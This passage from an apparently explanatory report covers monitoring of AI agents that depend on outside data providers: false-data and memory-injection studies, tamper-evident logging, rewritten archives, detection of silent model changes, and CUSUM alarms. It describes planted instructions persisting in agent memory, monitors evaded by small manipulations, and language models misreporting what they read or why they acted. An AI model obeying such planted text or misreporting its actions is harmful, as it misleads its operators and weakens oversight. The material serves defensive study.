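False data alone reproduced the full rise in unsuitable recommendations, while corrupted memory alone added about five percentage points. Wu and colleagues argue that memory still contributed substantially to the overall difference between sessions, since corrupted memory alone produced half as large a difference as the full attack. But two clean runs differed by 0.17, almost as much as the 0.19 produced by corrupted memory. Their claim that false headlines alone caused significant drift has the same problem, because their test showed that the difference was greater than zero, not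 that it was greater than the difference between clean runs.

One client's conversation shows how memory could make an error grow. At step 3 of the corrupted session, the agent saw that it had recently recommended Amazon and another risky stock, both on the basis of false data. It took this as a sign that the client accepted more risk, and raised the recorded risk tolerance from low to moderate. In the clean session, the tolerance stayed low until the client chose Tesla at step 12, when the agent raised it to moderate. In the corrupted session, the same choice raised it to high, and the recorded tolerances stayed one level apart until the end.

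Wu and colleagues searched 1,563 corrupted steps and found no agent that explicitly questioned whether its data were reliable. Claude did notice in about five of its 230 steps that the scores seemed to be reversed, but it accepted the other false figures. When the agents cited a score that the researchers had changed, they repeated the false value 80% of the time. They did so partly because agents of this kind are instructed to rely on the data they look up instead of on what they learned in training. That instruction usually prevents invented answers, but it also leaves the agent with little reason to doubt a false number.

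A simple monitor compared each risk score with a trusted list and raised an alarm if any score differed by more than one point. It caught the full attack at every step. It could not catch the version in which scores changed by at most one point, although unsuitable stocks appeared in 94% of steps in that version too. A one-point change can move a stock past a client's limit, just as a small change can move a forecast past 0.20. An exact comparison would have caught these changes because the true scores stayed the same, but a monitor has to allow some difference for ratings and prices that change legitimately. Another monitor compared each score with the one from the previous step. It missed even the full attack because the scores had been false from the start.

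These results come from ten clients and ten stocks. With so few stocks to choose from, unsuitable ones appeared often even in clean sessions. The main attack was deliberately extreme. The researchers ran the separate tests of memory and milder attacks only with Claude.

The design also ruled out several ways errors could have grown. The clients' messages came from recorded conversations, so bad advice couldn't change what the clients said next. The false data began at the first step, before the agent could come to trust any source. And the memory had only four short fields, with no room for free-form notes like those the factory's agent might keep. So while the experiment is strong evidence that false data can do harm at once, it is only weak evidence that errors don't accumulate slowly.

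### Planted instructions in long-term memory

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested richer memories over longer periods. The researchers built 155 sequences of up to 60 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Only the agent's long-term memory carried over from one task to the next. The researchers planted an instruction in one tool result, usually during the first task, and did not intervene again. They then checked whether the agent's memory system stored the instruction and retrieved it during later tasks, and whether the agent obeyed it.

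They compared five memory systems that store information in different ways, such as linked notes, extracted facts or a network of relationships. They also used a language model to refine the instruction for each system. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna when all the tasks in a sequence were of the same type.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Agent obeyed after refinement |
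|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% |

One exposure was therefore enough to affect later tasks in every system, but the effect did not depend on storage alone. Graphiti stored the instruction in almost every run but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks.

The instruction sometimes spread within the memory. When an agent obeyed it, the record of that task could contain the instruction again, so a later search might find the copy as well as the original. Copies appeared in 18–40% of the retrievals that contained the original instruction or a copy, depending on the system, and in 37–63% after refinement. The factory's agent could likewise write "bought backup because spikes are common" under an earlier false note, and the second note would seem to confirm the first.

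When Yang and colleagues mixed different types of task, the effect faded in four of the five systems, with the agent obeying the planted text less often once 30 tasks had passed than in the first ten. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta keeps a block of core memory permanently in view. When the researchers first filled each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, the agent obeyed in no more than 5.3% of later tasks with any system, and never with Letta. The planted text had to compete with everything else in the memory, and in Letta it seldom reached the permanent block.

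Yang and colleagues planted commands rather than false facts, so their figures don't show how long a false record of price spikes would last. An agent might refuse a suspicious command but has less reason to reject an ordinary-looking fact. The factory's agent does the same job every evening, so a false note about spikes would stay relevant, and the planted instructions had the most effect on the type of task they were written for. But true forecasts and outcomes would keep arriving and might outweigh the note. Until someone measures this, an operator who disconnects a false source should assume that it may still affect the agent through its memory, which may need a separate repair.

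## Records and comparison sources to set up before monitoring

An operator needs to keep records of a provider's forecasts from the agent's first day, because it may not be able to get them later. An operator who suspects in March that the forecasts changed in January needs January's forecasts, but the provider may answer old questions with a new model, and its archive may not match what it sent at the time. The operator also needs another source to compare the provider with, and past data that shows how the provider normally behaves.

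### What to log

Here is a complete log entry for an evening when the factory's agent bought backup power. The logging program adds the outcome and the revision later, as separate records with their own dates.

| Item | Record | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | No. 286, 13 October, with a fingerprint of entry 285 | Reveals edits to the log |
| Query | Sent 18:00:02: probability that any hourly price on 14 October exceeds $500 per megawatt-hour | Shows whether the question changed |
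| Signal | 0.21, received 18:00:03, with the full response | Scoring the provider |
| Version | Provider's label, "4.2" | Dating announced changes |
| Reference forecast | 0.13, received 18:00:05, not shown to the agent | Checking the signal before the outcome is known |
| Other inputs | Three news articles, saved in full | Finding other causes of the decision |
| Memory | Copy of all the agent's notes at 18:00:06 | Finding errors carried over from earlier days |
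| Agent | Model, version, instructions, settings and full reply | Separating a change in the agent from a change in the provider |
| Decision | Bought backup for $200 at 18:00:41; threshold 0.20 | Measuring influence and cost |
| Outcome, added 15 October | No spike; highest price $212, from the grid operator | Scoring the provider |
| Revision, added 1 December | Provider's archive now shows 0.16 | Detecting a rewritten history |

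The version label shows only when the provider made changes it disclosed. To catch undisclosed changes, the operator should also send a fixed set of probe questions repeatedly and save the answers to see whether they change. The actual outcomes used to check forecasts should come from someone other than the provider and, after the episode with the Paris sensor, preferably from more than one instrument.

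The copy of the agent's memory is the item an operator is most likely to leave out. Without it, the operator can't trace a purchase to errors that built up in the agent's notes over earlier days. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, warns that if a system doesn't record the source of its information when it receives it, a later auditor can only guess which record caused an action.

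Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, planted faults in 120 agent runs and tried to trace each one to the step that caused it. They found the right step in 16.7% of runs using only a log of tool calls, and in 98.3% using full records of what entered and left the agent's context and memory. When they removed the links showing which inputs fed which outputs, the figure fell to 48.3%. They designed the records with these kinds of fault in mind, so real failures would probably be harder to trace. They also didn't test plausible false numbers, and a log of what the agent read and did can't show that a number such as 0.21 was wrong.

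The program that runs the agent should write the log, because a language model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia keep the log where the agent can't change it, and include in each entry a *hash* of the previous one, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Editing an old entry breaks the chain. An operator could still rewrite the whole chain, so an operator that expects a dispute with its provider should lodge the latest hash with a third party every day.

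Saving full responses matters because a language model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that saves every model and tool response, then reuses them to reconstruct a past run exactly. The system can also copy a run up to a chosen point and continue it with one thing changed, which an operator needs to measure a provider's influence. Neither this system nor *Springdrift* (2026), another system for long-running agents, edits or deletes log records; both add corrections as new records.

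### When a provider rewrites its history

Suppose the factory kept no log and relied on its provider's archive. The only spike in these four days came on 16 October.

| Forecast for | As received | Archive on 1 November | Archive on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 14 October | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 15 October | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 October | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
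| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

By December, the provider seems to have predicted the spike. The purchase for 14 October now looks like the agent's mistake, since 0.16 is below the threshold. If the operator scores the revised archive every month, the operator will keep overrating the provider. If the operator scores the revised archive for the past and live forecasts from then on, the provider will seem to get much worse on the day live scoring begins, and the monitor will raise a false alarm.

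Commercial data providers have rewritten their historical data on a large scale. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared two downloads of Refinitiv's environmental, social and governance ratings of companies for 2011 to 2017, made six weeks apart in early 2021. Refinitiv had changed 86% of the ratings without announcing it, but the underlying company data had changed for only 6% of firms. Most of the rating changes came from how Refinitiv combined the data, which is harder for an outsider to check.

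An earlier revision, following an announced change of method in 2020, made the ratings look more useful to investors. Companies with higher environmental and social scores did not go on to earn higher stock returns in the original data, but in the rewritten data they did, by 0.94 percentage points a year for a typical difference in score. No investor could have earned that, because the rewritten scores didn't exist at the time. Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since investors choose ratings partly by how well they predict returns, though the pattern is only consistent with that motive and doesn't prove it.

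Accidental errors can do similar damage. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, in *Rewriting History*, compared seven downloads of I/B/E/S, a database of stock analysts' recommendations, made between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records changed from one download to the next. Some recommendations had changed, others had appeared or disappeared, and some had lost the analyst's name. The owner, Thomson Financial, attributed the changes mainly to data-handling mistakes. Even so, most of the older downloads made analysts' skill look more persistent than the corrected data did. *Analysts’ annual earnings forecasts and changes to the I/B/E/S database* compares the 2009 and 2015 versions of the I/B/E/S earnings forecasts. For the same years, the forecasts in the newer version are more accurate and less biased.

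Berg and colleagues want users to check whether they need the original data, which often survive only in saved copies. But Ljungqvist and colleagues tell researchers not to reuse old downloads, because the later data are more accurate. Each is right for a different purpose. Someone studying what analysts recommended wants the corrected record, while someone judging a provider wants the numbers it delivered, including the mistakes. The factory should therefore score the forecasts its agent received, and download the archive every month or so to check whether it still matches them.

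### Data vintages

Economists keep both kinds of record, because governments revise their statistics for decades. They call the data as they stood on a particular date a *vintage*. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, follow the American growth rate for the first quarter of 1977 through its vintages. The first official figure was 5.2%. It had risen to 9.6% by late 1980, fell to 5.6% in the February 1986 vintage, and was 5.0% in 2000. An economist who compared only the first and last figures would miss the large revisions between them.

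Revised data can also make a reasonable decision look foolish. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) applied a standard formula for setting interest rates to the figures available at the time and to the revised figures. The recommendations differed considerably, and he concluded that revised data give a misleading description of past policy.

Croushore and Stark's team had to copy much of its collection from old printed documents, and left out figures when it couldn't establish their publication date. They remark that the work would have been easy if someone had saved the data as time went on. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now does this. Whenever it updates a series in its public database, it stores the previous version in an archive called ALFRED, as FRED Blog's *Happy birthday, vintage data!* explains. FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* gives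 the example of an index of economic uncertainty that showed a 300% jump on 6 January 2021, an error corrected the next day. An agent that read the index that evening would have acted on the false jump, and its operator would need the saved version to find out why.

Outcomes can also be revised, so the operator should decide in advance which version counts. The first report of American employment for September 2017 showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, but later reports showed gains of up to 38,000. A forecast of job losses that looked right in October was wrong by the end of the year. For the factory, the version that counts is the price on its final bill, because that price determines its loss.

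### Choosing a reference forecast

A *reference forecast* is a forecast of the same event from a source that doesn't share the provider's inputs. It lets the operator check the provider's forecast the same evening instead of waiting months for enough outcomes, but only if the two sources are separate.

Suppose providers A and B both read the weather station from the earlier example, where spikes follow 25% of freezing evenings and 8% of other evenings. The factory also has a thermometer on its own roof and a rough rule based on past prices.

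| Evening | True probability | Provider A | Provider B | Factory's thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Freezing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Mild, but someone has chilled the station's sensor | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

A and B never differ by more than 0.01. An operator who used B to check A would be most misled on the third evening, when B would seem to confirm A's false number. The thermometer is less accurate on ordinary evenings, but it is the only one of the three that reveals the tampering.

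This doesn't show on the first two evenings, because all three sources agree fairly well. The operator has to trace the inputs by asking each provider who owns it and which stations, price feeds, weather models and news archives it uses. Some shared inputs are indirect. Two providers may use different weather forecasts that start from the same satellite data, or one may use a prediction-market price that the other's customers have moved.

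Providers may not say where their data comes from, or may not know, so the operator should also compare the providers' past forecasts and errors. Close agreement between forecasts is ambiguous on its own, since two good forecasters should agree whenever the evidence is clear. Days when both were badly wrong are more informative, especially if the cause later became known. For example, if a station failed and both forecasts jumped, the operator has found a shared input. But past errors won't reveal a shared sensor that has always worked, so the operator still needs to trace the inputs.

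Forecasters who share nothing can still have highly correlated errors, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. Suppose spikes come on one day in ten, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random, typically within 0.05 of 0.10. Whenever a spike comes, both are about 0.9 too low. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step, and the outcomes produce all of that correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older language models 568 questions with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. His conclusion that the models act as a single oracle with some noise goes too far, since shared outcomes can also produce a correlation that high. An operator can still use error correlations to rank possible reference forecasts of similar accuracy,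 because the same outcomes affect them all.

There is better evidence that forecasters share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so choosing the two best providers may be a poor way to get independent ones. Human-built models can also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) estimates that the combined American forecast of COVID-19 cases, which beat a simple baseline by 34%, would have beaten it by 97% if the contributing models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

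Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the most unusual forecaster can add more to a combination than the most accurate one. They tested combinations of five language models on 113 questions, using a score on which always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping Grok 4 from the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked third on its own. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The test is small and has no margins of error, so the ranking of these effects is more reliable than their sizes.

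A combination that improves accuracy may still fail as a check on manipulation. Aitchison and colleagues gathered the evidence for each question beforehand and supplied it in fixed prompts. If that evidence had included a fabricated article, Grok 4's different way of reasoning might not have helped. It is therefore more important for a reference forecast to use separate evidence than to come from a separate model.

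An independent reference can also miss information that the provider has. The factory's thermometer doesn't detect power station closures, so when a station closes and the provider correctly raises its forecast to 0.40, the reference stays near 0.10. A gap between the two is a reason to look for a cause, and a third source with different inputs can help show which of them is wrong.

### Choosing the baseline period

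The *baseline period* is the stretch of past data used to define normal behaviour when monitoring a provider. The operator uses it to calculate how high the provider's forecasts usually are, how much they usually differ from the reference, and how much that gap varies from day to day.

The baseline period should cover every season. If the factory used April to September, the higher forecasts of an ordinary January would set off a false alarm. Comparing the provider's forecasts with a reference removes much of this problem because both rise in winter, but the gap between them can also be seasonal, as the Weather Channel's bias was.

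A full year also provides more outcomes, though still not many. If spikes come on 10% of days, the factory can expect about 37 in a year, and that count typically varies by about six through chance. The gap from the reference is easier to measure. If the gap typically varies by 0.04 from day to day, and the days are independent, 90 days are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.004.

A new customer does not yet have a year of its own records. It could ask for the provider's archive, but the provider may have rewritten it, so another customer's log would be better evidence. If no such log is available, the new customer can start with a provisional baseline from its first few months and treat alarms in a new season with caution.

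The baseline should end well before anyone became suspicious, since a change may begin long before anyone notices it. The operator should also write down the dates before looking at the results, to avoid choosing, even unintentionally, a period that makes the provider look guilty or innocent.

An early baseline can still be contaminated. If the seller of backup power owned the provider from the start and always added 0.05, the baseline would include that 0.05 and the monitor would never raise an alarm. One of the monitors in the stock-recommendation experiment failed for this reason.

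So the operator has to test the baseline itself before relying on it, although no test can certify that it is clean. If the seller adds 0.05 to every forecast, the change should show up in the yearly total, because expected spikes will exceed actual ones by roughly three times what luck would typically produce. Raising only the forecasts between 0.15 and 0.20 to exactly 0.20 hardly changes the total, but it leaves 44 forecasts of 0.20 and none just below. A more careful seller would vary the numbers, and the factory's own log might then show no sign of the shading.

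### Updating the baseline

A fixed baseline goes out of date as power stations close, market rules change and providers improve their models. A rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous 90 days, adjusts to these changes automatically, but it also adjusts to manipulation. Suppose a provider gradually raises its forecasts by 0.05 over a year. The rolling average lags by about a month and a half, so the measured shift never exceeds about 0.006. Against a fixed baseline, it would reach the full 0.05.

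A safer approach is to keep the original baseline permanently and add a new one only when the operator can confirm a reason, such as a closure reported by the grid operator. The log should hold every baseline with its dates and reason, just as an economic archive holds every vintage. The operator should compare each new baseline with both the original and the latest, because ten accepted shifts of 0.005 would add up to 0.05.

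An announced model upgrade is harder to handle because the old baseline no longer describes the provider, but a dishonest provider could announce an upgrade just to get a new baseline. The operator should therefore test the months after an upgrade for contamination as carefully as it tested the first baseline. Until those months pass the tests, it should also keep comparing the new forecasts with the old baseline.

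## Detecting a changed provider before outcomes are known

Two checks can reveal a changed provider before outcomes are known. One tests whether the provider's model still answers the same questions in the same way, and the other tests whether its forecasts have moved away from the reference forecast.

### Repeating the same question

A probe question is one the operator sends repeatedly, so it is useful only if its right answer stays the same. "What is the chance of a spike tomorrow?" is a bad probe because the right answer changes from day to day. A better probe describes an invented evening in full, with a temperature, a wind speed and a list of working power stations, and asks for the probability of a spike. If the provider's answer then moves from 0.11 to 0.14, the change can't be due to the weather.

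A provider that uses a language model may give slightly different answers even when nothing has changed, so the operator first has to measure this normal variation, or noise floor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts by comparing two samples from one unchanged model, which should show no real difference. The paper cites earlier measurements in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers to the same input between 2.8% and 7% of the time.

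Suppose the invented evening drew these answers:

- September: 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12 (average 0.11)
- October: 0.13, 0.14, 0.14, 0.15 (average 0.14)

If the provider hadn't changed, each of the eight answers was equally likely to come in either month. There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them put the averages at least 0.03 apart: the actual split and the same split with the months swapped. So the chance of a gap this large from luck alone is 2/70, or about 3%. This is called a *permutation test*. It suits a single comparison, but frequent checks need a much stricter limit, because an operator who ran the test every hour and raised an alarm at the usual 5% level would get about 440 false alarms a year.

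The probes should also use the same connection and settings as the agent. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports the scores that xAI's Grok 4 gave when repeatedly asked to assess the same piece of pseudo-science. On the Grok website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, though xAI had documented no new version. The average score through the connection that programs use stayed at 24.8 throughout, so probes sent that way would have missed the change on the website.

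A model's settings can also hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful. Without reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes by giving every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These *log probabilities* show small changes that are hard to detect in the text. If the probability of an answer's first token rises from 0.90 to 0.91, a reader with only the text would need over 13,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference reliably.

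*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap monitor built on this idea. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes them alongside other customers' requests, so the monitor averages many readings and applies a permutation test to the averages. The prompt doesn't need to be related to the change, since further training usually alters most of a model's parameters and so shifts its response to almost any prompt.

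The researchers tested the monitor on 290 altered copies of five small models and compared it with two alternatives. The costs are for one round of requests hourly for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The last column gives the chance that the method rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | Yearly cost | Detection score |
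|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |

The margins of error for the first and third methods overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is lower cost. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many providers, and of the 710 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) that responded there, only 23% returned log probabilities.

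### Methods that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that does not need log probabilities. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. The operator sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. The model then gives the same first token every time for most prompts, but varies between two for a border input. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing.

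To find border inputs, the operator sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The operator then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and collects three new answers to each at every check. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a single border input would raise many false alarms. All five inputs would each get three identical answers in only about one check in a thousand.

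B3IT reached a detection score of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest competing method that also used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. B3IT fails when a provider hides the start of the model's output, as Amazon's service did for two models that reason before they answer.

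An operator can also test a model's ordinary writing for changes. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as length and emotional tone. They compared these features using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of September's reviews and 55% of October's have fewer than 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 15 percentage points. The test checks whether the largest such gap is too big to be explained by chance.

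Simple word counts worked best. In one experiment, two collections of 11,000 texts differed only in the share written by a newer model. Word counts detected a difference of three percentage points in 97% of comparisons, but never detected a difference of two. Dima and colleagues used models that are now several generations old. The method needs far more text than B3IT, but it works on any system that produces text.

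The test can also detect a change without identifying its cause. The researchers added a line telling a model to ignore the statement that it was "the brightest and happiest LLM ever". The test detected the change in 3,000 book reviews, which had become gloomier on average. An operator could not have guessed the cause from the shift in tone alone.

All three methods test a language model directly, but the factory receives only a number from its provider. The factory can use them if it knows which public model the provider relies on and can reach the same endpoint. It can also test the model that runs its own agent, since an unannounced change to that model could alter purchases even if the provider's forecasts stayed the same. To test the provider itself, the factory needs permission to submit invented evenings. It can then apply the permutation test to the probabilities the provider returns.

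### How often silent changes happen

Chauvin and colleagues ran the log-probability monitor every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Counting only the time each endpoint was monitored, that is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 for Fireworks and zero for OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints they monitored for a combined 6.9 years.

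Nobody has confirmed these changes. When the researchers asked four companies about some of them, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual reading, so they probably missed many small changes. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose parameters anyone can download, and customers might expect those models to be the most stable.

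In the B3IT study, daily checks on 53 endpoints found lasting changes on eight of them in 23 days. That is equivalent to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, but the study period was short and the endpoints were a different, mostly cheap set. One of the eight has a public explanation: Together AI recorded in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

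Provider announcements would not have been enough to follow such changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight published release notes, but at most four documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine companies offered dated versions in some form, and an operator can reduce this problem by requesting one instead of a general name. But none of the companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering was the one the company had named.

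Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. An operator should get written permission before starting regular probes.

### What a detected change means

A changed model may be worse, better or no different for the customer's purposes. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the system splits text. In 2025, accidental faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded 16% of requests to one of its models at the worst point and went unnoticed for weeks. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for an honest provider's output to shift, including new default instructions and a different temperature.

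Some tests can distinguish a new model from a new setting. In an experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a substituted model 78% of the time and a slight change in sampling temperature 8% of the time. Such an audit would help a customer who had paid for a particular model. It would be less useful to the factory, which needs good forecasts, because a substitute might forecast better.

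An unchanged model doesn't prove that the provider's forecasts are reliable either. Planted news, a heated sensor or a forecast raised after the model has produced it would not change the model's answer about an invented evening.

A provider can also recognise the probes, because few real customers send the letter "x" every hour. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could give consistent answers to such queries while changing everything else, or refuse them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests. The reason is unknown, and OpenAI still allowed these requests through its direct connection.

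*KBF* (2026), which presents a method for checking companies that resell access to models, favours probes that look harmless and are easy to replace. The factory could write 60 invented evenings in the style of its real queries, collect baseline answers to all of them, and use a different ten each month. Abraham and Bucknall expect such rotation to make gaming harder but not to prevent it.

### Comparing forecasts with a reference

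The second check would catch some of what the probes miss, because it uses the forecasts the agent receives. Each evening, the operator subtracts the reference forecast from the provider's forecast to get the *gap*. The check works only if the reference forecast uses inputs separate from the provider's, such as readings from the thermometer on the factory's roof.

Suppose the gap averaged zero during the baseline period, with a standard deviation of 0.06. This is noisier than the 0.04 assumed earlier for estimating a baseline. Now the provider starts adding 0.05 to every forecast. If the operator knew when the change began, a simple test of the average gap from that day on would need

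((1.645 + 0.84) × 0.06 / 0.05)² = 8.9, or about 9 days.

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. This version detects only an increase. A test for a change in either direction uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and needs about 12 days.

But the operator doesn't know whether or when the provider changed. Repeating the nine-day test throughout the year would give about two false alarms, and a real change might start in the middle of a nine-day block, where the normal days before it would make it harder to detect.

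The *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, avoids both problems. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory inspection. It keeps a running total of deviations beyond a small allowance:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is today's gap minus its baseline average, divided by the standard deviation, and *k* is the allowance. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't push it low enough to hide a later change. The alarm goes off when *S*ₜ passes a limit *h*. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the defaults in the statistics program JMP. For the factory, these correspond to an allowance of 0.03 and a limit of 0.30 in units of probability.

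In this invented run, the provider begins adding 0.05 on the fourth evening.

| Evening | Provider | Reference | Gap | Gap − 0.03 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
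| 7 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 13 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.34 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the tenth evening of the change. No single gap was extreme, since the largest, 0.14, is only 2.3 standard deviations. The total was last zero on evening 3, which correctly suggests that the change began on evening 4. By the alarm, forecasts had reached 0.20 on evenings 5, 9 and 13, and all three would have been below 0.20 without the added 0.05.

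The operator should keep a second total for falling gaps, using −*z*ₜ in place of *z*ₜ. The gap can fall because the provider has started to understate the risk or because the reference has become too high.

### How long a CUSUM takes

The *average run length* is the average number of days before an alarm. The statistics company SAS publishes tables of average run lengths for CUSUMs with different settings. The figures below are for a pair of totals, one to detect upward shifts and one to detect downward shifts, with an allowance of 0.5.

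| Limit | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of 0.045 | Days to detect a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 465 | 17 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 21 | 12 |

A shift of 0.05 is 0.83 standard deviations, which falls between the two shifts in the table. With a limit of 5, detecting it takes about 14 days on average, and the invented run was a little faster. A shift of 0.03 takes 38 days to detect, and a shift of 0.015 takes 139. If the operator watched only for rising gaps, false alarms would come every 931 days instead of every 465.

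A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever one evening's gap exceeded three standard deviations. According to JMP, this rule takes an average of 82 days to detect a shift of 0.045, compared with 17 for the CUSUM, and it raises false alarms slightly more often, at one every 370 days.

These are averages, and individual waits vary a lot. With false alarms every 465 days on average, the factory still has roughly an even chance of one in its first year. SigmaXL, another software company, points out that the tables also assume the operator knows the true average and standard deviation of the gap. An average estimated from only 16 days of data would typically be off by 0.015. The CUSUM would register that error as a real shift and raise a false alarm about every 139 days. Ninety days of data reduce the typical error to about 0.006.

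Alarm limits that work for one provider may not work for another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), CUSUM rules developed on one language model and applied unchanged to two others caught 6 of 18 planted drifts in one and 1 of 18 in the other. The factory should set its limits from its own provider's baseline and test them by adding a known shift to old forecasts and measuring how long the alarm takes to go off.

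### Correlated days

The tables assume that each day's gap is independent of the last. But a cold spell might last a week, and the factory's rough rule might underestimate the risk every evening. The seven gaps would then share one cause but look like seven separate pieces of evidence that the provider has changed.

Suppose the correlation between one day's gap and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further day. Over long periods, the average gap then varies as much as it would with a third as many independent days. The fixed test needs about 25 days instead of 9. An unadjusted CUSUM would still react quickly to a real shift, but by a rough approximation it would raise a false alarm about once a month instead of once every fifteen months.

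The operator can remove the part of today's gap that can be predicted from yesterday's. With a correlation of 0.5, this means subtracting half of yesterday's gap and running the CUSUM on the remainder. The remainders are independent, with a standard deviation of about 0.052, so false alarms return to one every 465 days. But after the first day, a steady shift of 0.05 changes each remainder by only 0.025, about half a standard deviation, and takes about 38 days to detect. Lowering the allowance to 0.25 and raising the limit to 8 shortens this to about 29 days, with a false alarm every 368 days. For this factory, the correlation between days therefore lengthens the detection delay from two weeks to a month or more.

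### Why the provider's forecasts are not enough

An operator without a reference might instead compare this month's forecasts with last month's, perhaps with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If the average forecast has risen from 0.10 to 0.25, the test will show convincingly that the forecasts have changed, but not whether the provider or the world has changed.

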